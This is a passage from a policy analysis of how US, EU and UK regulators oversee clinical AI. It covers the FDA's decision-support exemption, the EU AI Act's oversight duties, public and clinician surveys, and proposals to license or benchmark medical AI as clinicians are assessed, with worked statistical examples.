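The policy on single recommendations is also partly circular. Suppose a program recommends one antibiotic per patient and is wrong for 5% of them. For those patients, its choice was not the only appropriate option, and may not have been appropriate at all. Finding this out requires testing the program, but the policy lets the company sell it without showing the FDA any test results. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said how it will judge whether only one option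 is appropriate. The agency may intend to judge whole types of software instead of individual recommendations, which would be easier to apply but would not solve the problem.

The exemption's reasoning doesn't fit risk scores well. Another of the FDA's examples is a score that estimates a patient's chance of dying within a year of a lung transplant, which a doctor has no way to confirm independently. The doctor has to rely on studies of the score's accuracy, which are what an FDA review would examine.

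#### Automation bias is still a factor

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA's new guidance moved automation bias to a different part of the document. Some accounts, including Mondaq's, incorrectly report that the agency no longer considers it. The FDA used to discuss automation bias when deciding whether software merely supports a clinician's decision, and now discusses it when deciding whether the clinician can independently review the advice. Faruq and Deoras confirm that the agency still considers how automated the software is and how quickly the clinician must act.

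Software for urgent decisions is therefore usually still regulated as a medical device. One example officials give is software that analyses patients' records for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm, as Epic's model does. They reason that clinicians in a hurry have less time to consider other information. The experiments support this only in part, since time pressure made pathologists' errors larger but no more frequent.

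Cooley, a law firm that advises software companies, objects that the FDA's only citation on automation bias is an aeronautics article from 2004. The criticism is fair, but it isn't a reason to drop the concern, because the FDA could now cite much stronger medical evidence, such as the mammography experiment.

Lawyers disagree about how much the new guidance matters. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, since many of the old policies remain. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the lighter disclosure requirements because they found the 2022 version almost impossible to meet. Although they advise device companies, they question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that software that produces risk scores and likely diagnoses may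 endanger patients if nobody has properly validated it.

### How the EU combines two laws

A medical AI system in the EU must satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation classifies software by how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, or class III if an error could cause death or irreversible harm. For all of these classes, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national government) must assess the product before sale. The manufacturer needs a clinical evaluation, which may draw on its own trials, published studies or data from equivalent devices. The manufacturer must also keep collecting evidence after the sale.

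EU device law has no general exemption for advice that a clinician can check. A company could therefore sell a text-based diagnostic assistant to American doctors without any review but need a notified body's approval to sell it to French doctors.

The AI Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, and adds further duties. The notified body can check both sets of requirements in one procedure. Two articles of the Act deal directly with how people use the system:

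- Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

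A manufacturer could comply with Article 13 by explaining clearly what the system does, how accurate it is and when it tends to fail. The article does not require a true account of how the system reached each answer. A hospital may find accurate figures for its own kinds of patient more useful than a convincing explanation of one answer.

Article 14 is more demanding than the US condition because it requires effective oversight. But it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and making people aware of automation bias may achieve little, since the doctors in the planted-error trial had AI training and still missed errors. A manufacturer could provide stronger evidence of effective oversight by planting errors in a realistic test and reporting how many the users caught.

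These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. For the high-risk uses listed separately in the AI Act, including emergency triage of patients, the date is now 2 December 2027. The device law gives hospitals some protection in the meantime, but they can't yet rely on the AI Act to get the information required by Article 13.

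### Uses that escape review

General chatbots mostly fall outside medical device law in both the US and the EU because their makers do not present them as medical products. A chatbot built to advise kidney patients on their drugs is a device, but a general chatbot that gives the same advice may not be, provided that its maker does not promote it for that purpose. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, but this disclosure does not show whether the medical advice is right.

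Health Foundation polling has found that many people in the UK, especially younger people, already use general chatbots for health advice. Regulators could ask companies to test how their chatbots answer the most common medical questions, which the companies can identify from users' conversations. Regulators can't easily require tests of every question a user might ask.

The FDA also includes patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the outputs that can qualify for the decision-support exemption. If a language model leaves a drug allergy out of a summary, the doctor can discover the omission only by going back to the full record. The summary would save no effort if doctors did this every time, so few are likely to check thoroughly.

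In separate guidance in January 2026, the FDA also loosened its policy on wearable devices. It had previously told the company WHOOP that its blood pressure feature was a medical device because blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosis. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, a non-invasive wearable can now estimate blood pressure without FDA review if its maker intends it only for wellness. It can suggest that the user see a health professional, but it can't describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who may not understand why they should see a doctor.

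### What the UK call for evidence found

The UK is still deciding how to change its rules. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, invited public comment between December 2025 and February 2026 to inform the recommendations of a national commission. It received 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 73% disagreed that the present framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. 61% disagreed that the clinical evidence requirements are sufficient, and 65% disagreed that monitoring after sale is.

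These percentages do not show what the UK public thinks, because the respondents volunteered, and people who are worried about a subject are more likely to respond. If only 40% of the public thought the safety rules insufficient, but those people were four times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up 73% of the responses, which is the figure the MHRA got. The true share could also be higher than 73%, and having more volunteers would not remove this uncertainty.

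The differences between groups are more informative, though they have the same weakness. MHRA (2026) gives these results:

| | Patients and public | Health professionals | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules are insufficient | 83% | 66% | 54% |
| Framework is too loose or somewhat loose | 77% | 52% | Not given |
| Framework is too restrictive or somewhat restrictive | Not given | 37% | 65% |

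Most industry respondents also thought that the rules on safety and clinical evidence were insufficient, even though most found the framework restrictive. These views are compatible, because a company may spend months on paperwork without learning what kind of trial the regulator wants, and would gain from a rule that was both clearer and stricter. Some of the 61% may therefore have wanted better guidance on which trials to run rather than more trials.

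HTN reports that 34% of respondents wanted significant reform and 35% a complete overhaul, but the MHRA gives those figures for patients and the public only. In most other groups, between 54% and 59% wanted significant reform without a complete overhaul.

### What patients and the public want

Polls with proper sampling give a better picture of public opinion. In December 2025 the Health Foundation, a UK charity, surveyed 2,214 adults through a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruited from random addresses. People were most comfortable with AI for administrative tasks and least comfortable with using it to decide who gets care first. They found every use less acceptable without human oversight, and the drop was largest for riskier clinical uses.

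Many respondents thought AI must be at least as safe as the best health professionals, and a consistent minority thought it could never be safe enough. Requiring AI to match the best professionals could seriously harm people whose only alternative is to see nobody, and people answering a general question about safety aren't asked to weigh that harm.

The Health Foundation and Ipsos held a series of three workshops with 75 members of the public in England and Wales, who heard from experts and discussed real uses of AI. The participants gave priority to accuracy, effectiveness and human oversight. They supported quicker approval for low-risk tools, stricter checks for high-risk ones, and continuous monitoring of tools in use.

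The charity National Voices held smaller workshops with 26 people from groups that such research often misses: young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities. They wanted plain information about when AI is used, the chance to speak to a person and a way to opt out. They cared more about who would be accountable for harm than about how the technology works. Participants with learning disabilities wanted a much higher standard of safety for high-stakes decisions. There were only six of them, too few to represent people with learning disabilities in general, but their view is a reason to include this group when testing a system.

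A review of 32 UK studies found that human oversight was the condition people mentioned most consistently. But most of the studies asked about hypothetical uses, so people may become more relaxed after a system helps them, or less relaxed after it makes a mistake.

### What would make clinicians rely on AI

Doctors also want more oversight. When the American Medical Association surveyed about 1,200 US physicians in late 2024, 47% ranked increased oversight first among the regulatory steps that would raise their trust in AI tools. Respondents also wanted ways to report problems, privacy assurances, and tools that fit into their existing work. The survey is now almost two years old, and doctors have used much more capable systems since then.

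In February and March 2026, the MHRA spoke with 117 people from 31 UK healthcare organisations and professional networks. Participants were sceptical of accuracy figures from controlled settings and wanted evidence that AI helps real patients, including those with complicated illnesses. They also wanted to understand how a system produces its advice and to feel able to challenge it. Junior staff might find it hard to challenge advice from a product their hospital has endorsed, and better software alone can't fix that.

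Their other main worry was liability. In the call for evidence, 50% of health professionals said that existing law is unfit for AI, and another 36% saw gaps in it. At a separate meeting of eight organisations, mostly AI companies, participants feared that clinicians would become "liability sinks", who take the blame for faults in software they did not design. The companies preferred clearer guidance to new laws, but they have a financial interest in that preference, because they would have to pay more claims if the law moved liability from clinicians to manufacturers.

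### Where law, clinicians and patients differ

| | Rules in force | Clinicians | Patients and public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before use | Often accuracy or similarity to an older product | Benefit to real patients | Safety as good as the best professionals |
| Human review | Can exempt a product from US review | Keep the final decision | Want it for nearly every clinical use |
| Explanation | Mostly general information about the product | Advice they can understand and challenge | To know when AI is used, and who is accountable |
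| After sale | Depends heavily on manufacturers | Easier reporting of problems | Continuous monitoring |

Current rules, clinicians and patients all favour human review. The US decision-support exemption lets companies provide less evidence when a clinician can check the system's advice, whereas patients and the public want that check in addition to strong evidence about the system. Requiring both is safer unless the company can show that reviewers catch most of the serious errors, which the exemption does not require.

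Current rules differ most from what clinicians ask for on evidence of benefit. A company can meet the US rules for many products without showing that any patient became healthier, and EU law may accept studies of an equivalent device. Clinicians are asking for evidence closer to that from the trials in Nairobi, which involved thousands of patients and still left the benefit uncertain. Regulators could reasonably demand a trial of that size for a system that will influence millions of diagnoses, but not for every scheduling tool or spelling correction.

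Clinicians want explanations for AI advice, but explanations can make the advice more persuasive without helping doctors spot its mistakes. Patients want to know when AI has influenced their care, which is a much easier request to meet. A hospital could add a sentence to the appointment letter, with a telephone number for questions.

Liability is unsettled. The MHRA asked respondents to consider a clinician who overrides correct advice from an AI tool, and another who follows advice that turns out to be wrong. Respondents disagreed on whether to blame the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer, and many wanted them to share responsibility. If the law blames the clinician in both cases, a cautious doctor may prefer not to see the AI's advice, even when it is better than the doctor's own judgment.

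## Proposals to assess AI as clinicians are assessed

Some researchers and policy groups want governments to assess medical AI much as they assess doctors, through exams, supervised practice and a licence that a regulator can withdraw. Bressman and colleagues proposed licensing AI in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. Two more proposals appeared in 2026, one by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* in May and one by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*. The FDA cites both 2026 articles in a discussion paper about adapting the idea to medical devices, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

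A working scheme also needs rules on who issues the licence, what evidence they require, what work it covers, and how the holder can lose it. The Cicero Institute, a US think tank, offers state legislatures a model law that covers all of these, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026).

### A state licence for AI companies

Under the Cicero Institute's law, the company running an AI service would hold a licence as a new type of healthcare provider. The director of the state's licensing division would decide which companies get one, advised by a nine-person board appointed by the governor. Four members would be licensed health professionals, one would represent the public, and four would have expertise in a field such as AI, ethics or patient safety.

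The licence a company needs depends on what its AI does and how serious the patient's condition is:

| | Preventive care | Long-term or non-critical condition | Critical or urgent condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives information | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Gives advice | No licence | No licence | Level 1, if people rely on it in place of clinical judgement |
| Acts under supervision | Level 2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | Level 2 | Level 2 |
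| Acts alone | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |

AI with a level 2 or 3 licence could prescribe any drug except controlled substances.

New licences would be provisional, normally for two years. During that time the state could limit where the AI works and how many patients it treats, or require physicians to review a set number of cases first, as Utah does with prescription renewals. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent clinician in the same or a similar specialty. The company would then report the AI's performance every year. The director could suspend the licence if safety got worse, or restrict or revoke it if care fell below the accepted standard.

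The standard for a full licence is demanding, but other parts of the law would let companies avoid providing some of the evidence. If the director missed the deadline for a decision, usually 90 days after receiving a complete application, a company that swore it met the minimum requirements would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days. A company with a licence from a state with similar rules could usually skip the provisional stage, so a licence from one lenient state could help get a product into several others.

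The limits on patient numbers also have a large exception. With a physician's referral or statement, a company could treat any consenting patient who has several chronic conditions, lives in an area short of doctors or cannot get a timely appointment. Requirements for physicians to review cases would still apply. But a cap of 500 patients would do little to limit numbers in a rural county, and the exempt patients would include some of the sickest.

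Any new rule that substantially restricted what licensed AI may do would need written evidence of a risk to patients and the votes of six of the nine board members. Any four members could therefore block it, however good the evidence was. The Cicero Institute reasonably wants to stop doctors from using safety rules to protect their income, but requiring evidence of a risk already does most of that. The voting rule applies equally to justified restrictions and self-interested ones.

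The law is also meant to avoid FDA regulation by treating clinical AI as a professional service instead of a device. It would let companies offer services that the FDA has not cleared, but it would not permit anything that federal law expressly prohibits. If the FDA decided that a service was an illegal device, the state licence would not protect the company.

### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, on 18 August 2026. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The FDA does not address whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

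The FDA is considering assessing generative AI much as clinicians are assessed, with a combination of benchmarks, clinical tests and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*. Examiners do not test clinicians on every situation they may meet. They test a sample of knowledge and reasoning, then watch the person work. The FDA argues for a similar approach to generative systems because nobody can test every possible input.

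The amount of evidence required would depend on where the software falls on a grid. One axis is what the software does: give information, direct someone towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could cause. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software only gives advice. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

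The FDA would judge advice by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower its risk. The FDA might rank software for patients as riskier than software for clinicians because patients are less able to spot mistakes. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that the FDA singles out measurement functions, whose users may have no way to tell whether a result is correct.

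Suppose a company develops an app for adults who already take drugs for high blood pressure. Patients measure their pressure at home for a week and answer questions about dizziness and missed tablets. (The app, its tests and all the figures about it are illustrative, while the grid, the ten benchmark elements and the five kinds of clinical test come from the FDA's paper.) The app could do any of four things with the readings:

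- show the patient their average blood pressure
- tell the patient to take a higher dose
- change the dose under the supervision of a doctor who can stop it
- change the dose without anyone reviewing the decision

These match the four kinds of activity on the grid. As for consequences, too high a dose of a blood pressure drug can make an older person faint and break a hip, and some of these drugs can harm the kidneys or an unborn baby. The FDA ranks advice on adjusting insulin as high risk, and a wrong insulin dose usually does harm faster than a wrong dose of a blood pressure drug. An app that changed blood pressure drugs by itself would therefore probably belong near the high-risk corner of the grid, but not in it.

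The company still wouldn't know what evidence it needed. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said how much testing each part of the grid requires, or how the grid fits with existing device classes.

### Ten things to benchmark

The FDA suggests ten elements for benchmarks, and companies would choose among these elements based on the product's purpose and risk. The right-hand column gives an example test of the blood pressure app for each element.

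| Element | Illustrative test |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | During a routine chat, a patient reports a reading of 210/125 and chest pain |
| Staying within scope | A patient repeatedly asks the app to change her antidepressant too |
| Recognising uncertainty | Home and clinic readings differ by 30 points |
| Clinical knowledge | A patient takes ibuprofen every day, which can raise blood pressure |
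| Gathering information | A patient is pregnant but mentions it only if asked |
| Working with numbers | A patient types 318 instead of 138 |
| Communication | A patient who reads poorly has to explain the new dose in his own words |
| Consistency | Testers enter the same case 100 times in different words |
| Performance across groups | Testers compare results by age, sex, dialect and reading level |
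| Acting safely as an agent | The pharmacy's computer returns an error, and the app must avoid ordering the drug twice |

The company would have to test the finished app, because a safe language model can become unsafe when someone adds bad instructions or connects it to the wrong records. It would set the pass marks before testing. The people judging the answers should be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA would apply the same rule to any language model used as a judge.

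To assess escalation, testers would count both missed emergencies and false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 chats involve an emergency. If the app detects 98 of these but wrongly raises the alarm in 5% of the other chats, it will send 495 people for urgent care they don't need, about five for every real emergency it detects. Making the app less cautious would lower that number, but the app would probably miss more emergencies.

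The company could make testing easier by using fixed rules to set the dose and the language model only to talk to the patient. Testers could then check the dosing rules exhaustively, although the language model could still pass wrong information to the rules. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes a product called UpDoc that uses this design. The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 for use under a clinician's supervision.

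### Five kinds of clinical test

Benchmarks cannot fully show how a system will perform with real patients, so the FDA would also ask for "clinical confirmation". It describes five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients to the system. For the blood pressure app, they might work as follows:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The company runs the app on 2,000 past patients' records and compares its doses with those their doctors chose.
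2. **Shadow deployment.** The app receives current patients' readings, but nobody giving care sees its decisions.
3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors use the app. One has stopped taking his tablets because of a cough and is embarrassed to say so.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Doctors review real cases and judge the app's decisions, perhaps without knowing which ones came from a human.
5. **Prospective study.** Patients use the app and researchers follow their health, possibly in a randomised trial.

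The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study, but simpler tests would leave a large gap in the evidence for this app. Treating high blood pressure takes a series of dose adjustments, and in a shadow deployment the doctor's dose determines the next week's readings. The test can therefore show whether the app's individual decisions look sensible, but not what would happen to a patient who followed them for three months.

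Clinician adjudication also depends on what the clinicians can see, as the study in Kano showed. Clinicians adjudicating the blood pressure app would need information from outside it, such as a nurse's own measurements.

A randomised trial would be fairly small if its main outcome was blood pressure. Suppose patients' systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the company wants to show that the app's patients do no more than 3 points worse than patients under ordinary care. With 90% power and one-sided significance of 2.5%, the trial would need 2 × 10.5 × 15² / 3², or 525 patients per arm. A trial of this size makes sense because lower blood pressure is already known to prevent strokes. It would reveal little about rare harms, though. If none of the 525 patients using the app had a serious complication, the true rate could still be almost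 0.6%.

When there is no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing a product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the median clinician in practice. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how an "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability, or whether it would reassure patients.

### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before a product goes on sale, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for declining performance. This could get useful products to patients sooner and detect problems that no test would have predicted.

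Some patients would also come to harm before anyone noticed a fault. Suppose the blood pressure app makes one seriously harmful decision per 500 patients. It would have a 14% chance of getting through 1,000 test cases without such an error. If the FDA then allowed it on sale and clinicians reviewed a random 5% of patients, they would see an average of one harmful decision for every 10,000 patients treated, about 20 of whom would have come to serious harm. If the FDA instead limited the app to 1,000 patients at first and clinicians reviewed them all, they would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one harmful decision, and an average of two patients would come to serious harm.

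The trade is therefore much safer with a cap on patient numbers and thorough early review. It is also easier to justify when current care is poor, as it is for high blood pressure, because delay leaves more people at risk of strokes. It would be harder to justify for a product whose mistakes take years to appear, such as one that decides who needs a cancer scan.

Lenz writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA has suggested this kind of trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. She thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit the FDA's existing processes, but those for monitoring may need new legal powers. The law firm article on Mondaq concludes that the approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

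### Comments and next steps

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses including device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks for objective criteria and worked examples so that similar products from different companies get the same place on the grid. It also warns against sharp boundaries, because companies might design products to stay just inside the easier category. For instance, the maker of the blood pressure app could change "take two tablets" to "many people with your readings take two tablets", which wouldn't make the app any safer.

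The Chamber also argues that the FDA should not assume software is riskier just because patients use it, since some of it only gives them information to discuss at their next appointment. Its members would benefit, but the point is fair because professional users miss many errors too. However, the blood pressure app gives people instructions to change their dose that day, and the FDA has good reason to be stricter with software like this when no clinician is involved.

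Rick Abramson, who directs digital health at the FDA, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That could take years. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, the FDA has to decide on individual products, and those decisions may set policy in practice.

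Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. Comments are due by 1 December 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

In the UK, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations to the government on 10 September. Its remit covered clinical practice, accountability and how healthcare organisations govern their use of AI, as well as device safety. That breadth is useful because device rules can't cover what a clinician or hospital should do after buying a product.

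### Whether an exam can still sample competence

Passing one part of an exam is weaker evidence of ability on the untested parts for an AI system than for a doctor, because an AI system's abilities aren't correlated in the way a doctor's are. The Chamber makes the related objection that the word "competency" suggests a general, human-like ability the system may not have, so it wants the FDA to assess specific tasks.

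The FDA's proposal partly answers both objections. Its ten elements include skills that medical examiners assume candidates already have, such as noticing an impossible number, and the tests would depend on the product's intended use. However, testers still have to generalise from the cases they try to other cases within the same element. For example, an app that refuses to change an antidepressant may agree to change a heart drug when the patient sounds desperate.

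A narrow scope reduces this problem. If the blood pressure app can adjust only two types of drug, testers can cover a large share of the situations it will face, which they could not do for a chatbot that acts as a general practitioner. The FDA's approach is therefore less reliable the more of a doctor's job a product does.

### What the licence covers when the model changes

Under the Cicero Institute's law, the company holds the licence and keeps it when the software changes. It must store a copy of each version for two years and report its performance annually, but the law does not explicitly require a new version to pass the benchmarks before patients use it. With monthly updates, the two-year provisional period would cover 24 versions, and the company could get its full licence when the latest one had been in use for only a month. The company also does not have to store copies of outside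 language models that it cannot access, so if one of those caused an error, investigators might be unable to recreate the error.

The FDA would assess the finished product as the company intends to use it, which makes it clearer what the evidence covers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of rules for changes to a product. Companies might only have to document some changes internally, but would need the agency's permission before making others. The FDA also asks how a company could detect changes that a supplier makes to the underlying model.

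Under one proposal, the supplier would describe its model to the FDA in a confidential file and commit to giving notice of updates. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA recognises that suppliers have little incentive to disclose this information. A hospital or device company with a large contract could demand notice from the supplier, but a small start-up probably couldn't.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a company can rerun benchmarks overnight, whereas doctors go years between assessments. But no company can repeat a six-month trial for every monthly update, so the amount of retesting should depend on the change. Benchmarks would be enough for new wording on a button. If the blood pressure app switched to a different language model, the company could also repeat the shadow deployment and have clinicians review every decision for a few weeks.

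### Who suffers when a licence is lost

Software cannot lose a career as a clinician can, so any penalty has to fall on the company. The Cicero Institute's proposed law would require background checks on anyone who owns at least 10% of the company and on its medical director, the physician who oversees safety. But the medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's mistakes.

The company would also need malpractice insurance. The law gives $3 million in total cover as an example, but would require companies to consider the number of patients. If a fault harmed 1,000 people, $3 million would provide $3,000 for each. The law would also cap damages for pain and suffering for companies with provisional licences, unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse.

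Revoking a licence could harm patients. When one doctor stops practising, other doctors can usually take over the patients, but if the blood pressure app had 500,000 users, revocation would leave all of them without it on the same day. The law requires each company to have a plan for closing down, including the transfer of patients' data within 72 hours, but patients would still need someone to renew their prescriptions. A regulator might therefore hesitate to revoke the licence of a product that many people depend on.

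Regulators have better options than revocation. They could stop the app from adjusting one drug, or make it send older patients to a doctor until the company fixes a fault. Device regulators can also restrict products, so such orders don't depend on calling the app a clinician.

### Whether this adds anything to device testing

Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation", the testing that device makers already do. She also thinks the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a company should specify what a generative product must do before setting its pass marks. For the blood pressure app, the company would have to decide when raising a dose is acceptable, and doctors disagree about some cases.

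She is largely right that the methods are not new. But the FDA is also asking whether independent organisations could maintain test data and do part of the assessment. If every company had to pass the same tests, hospitals could compare products directly, which they can't do when each company designs its own. The organisation running the tests would have to keep replacing the questions, or developers would train their products to pass them.

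State licensing would mostly add legal duties, such as carrying insurance and meeting a standard of care. These could help an injured patient get compensation, but they don't show that a product works. The word "licensed" could also mislead patients, who may assume the AI has had something like a doctor's training.

The most useful idea to borrow from medicine is to remove supervision one task at a time. A regulator could let the blood pressure app lower doses by itself after clinicians had checked 3,000 such decisions and found no serious errors, while a doctor continued to approve every increase. If it has the legal power, the FDA could make this arrangement a condition of sale, without anyone having to license software as a clinician.
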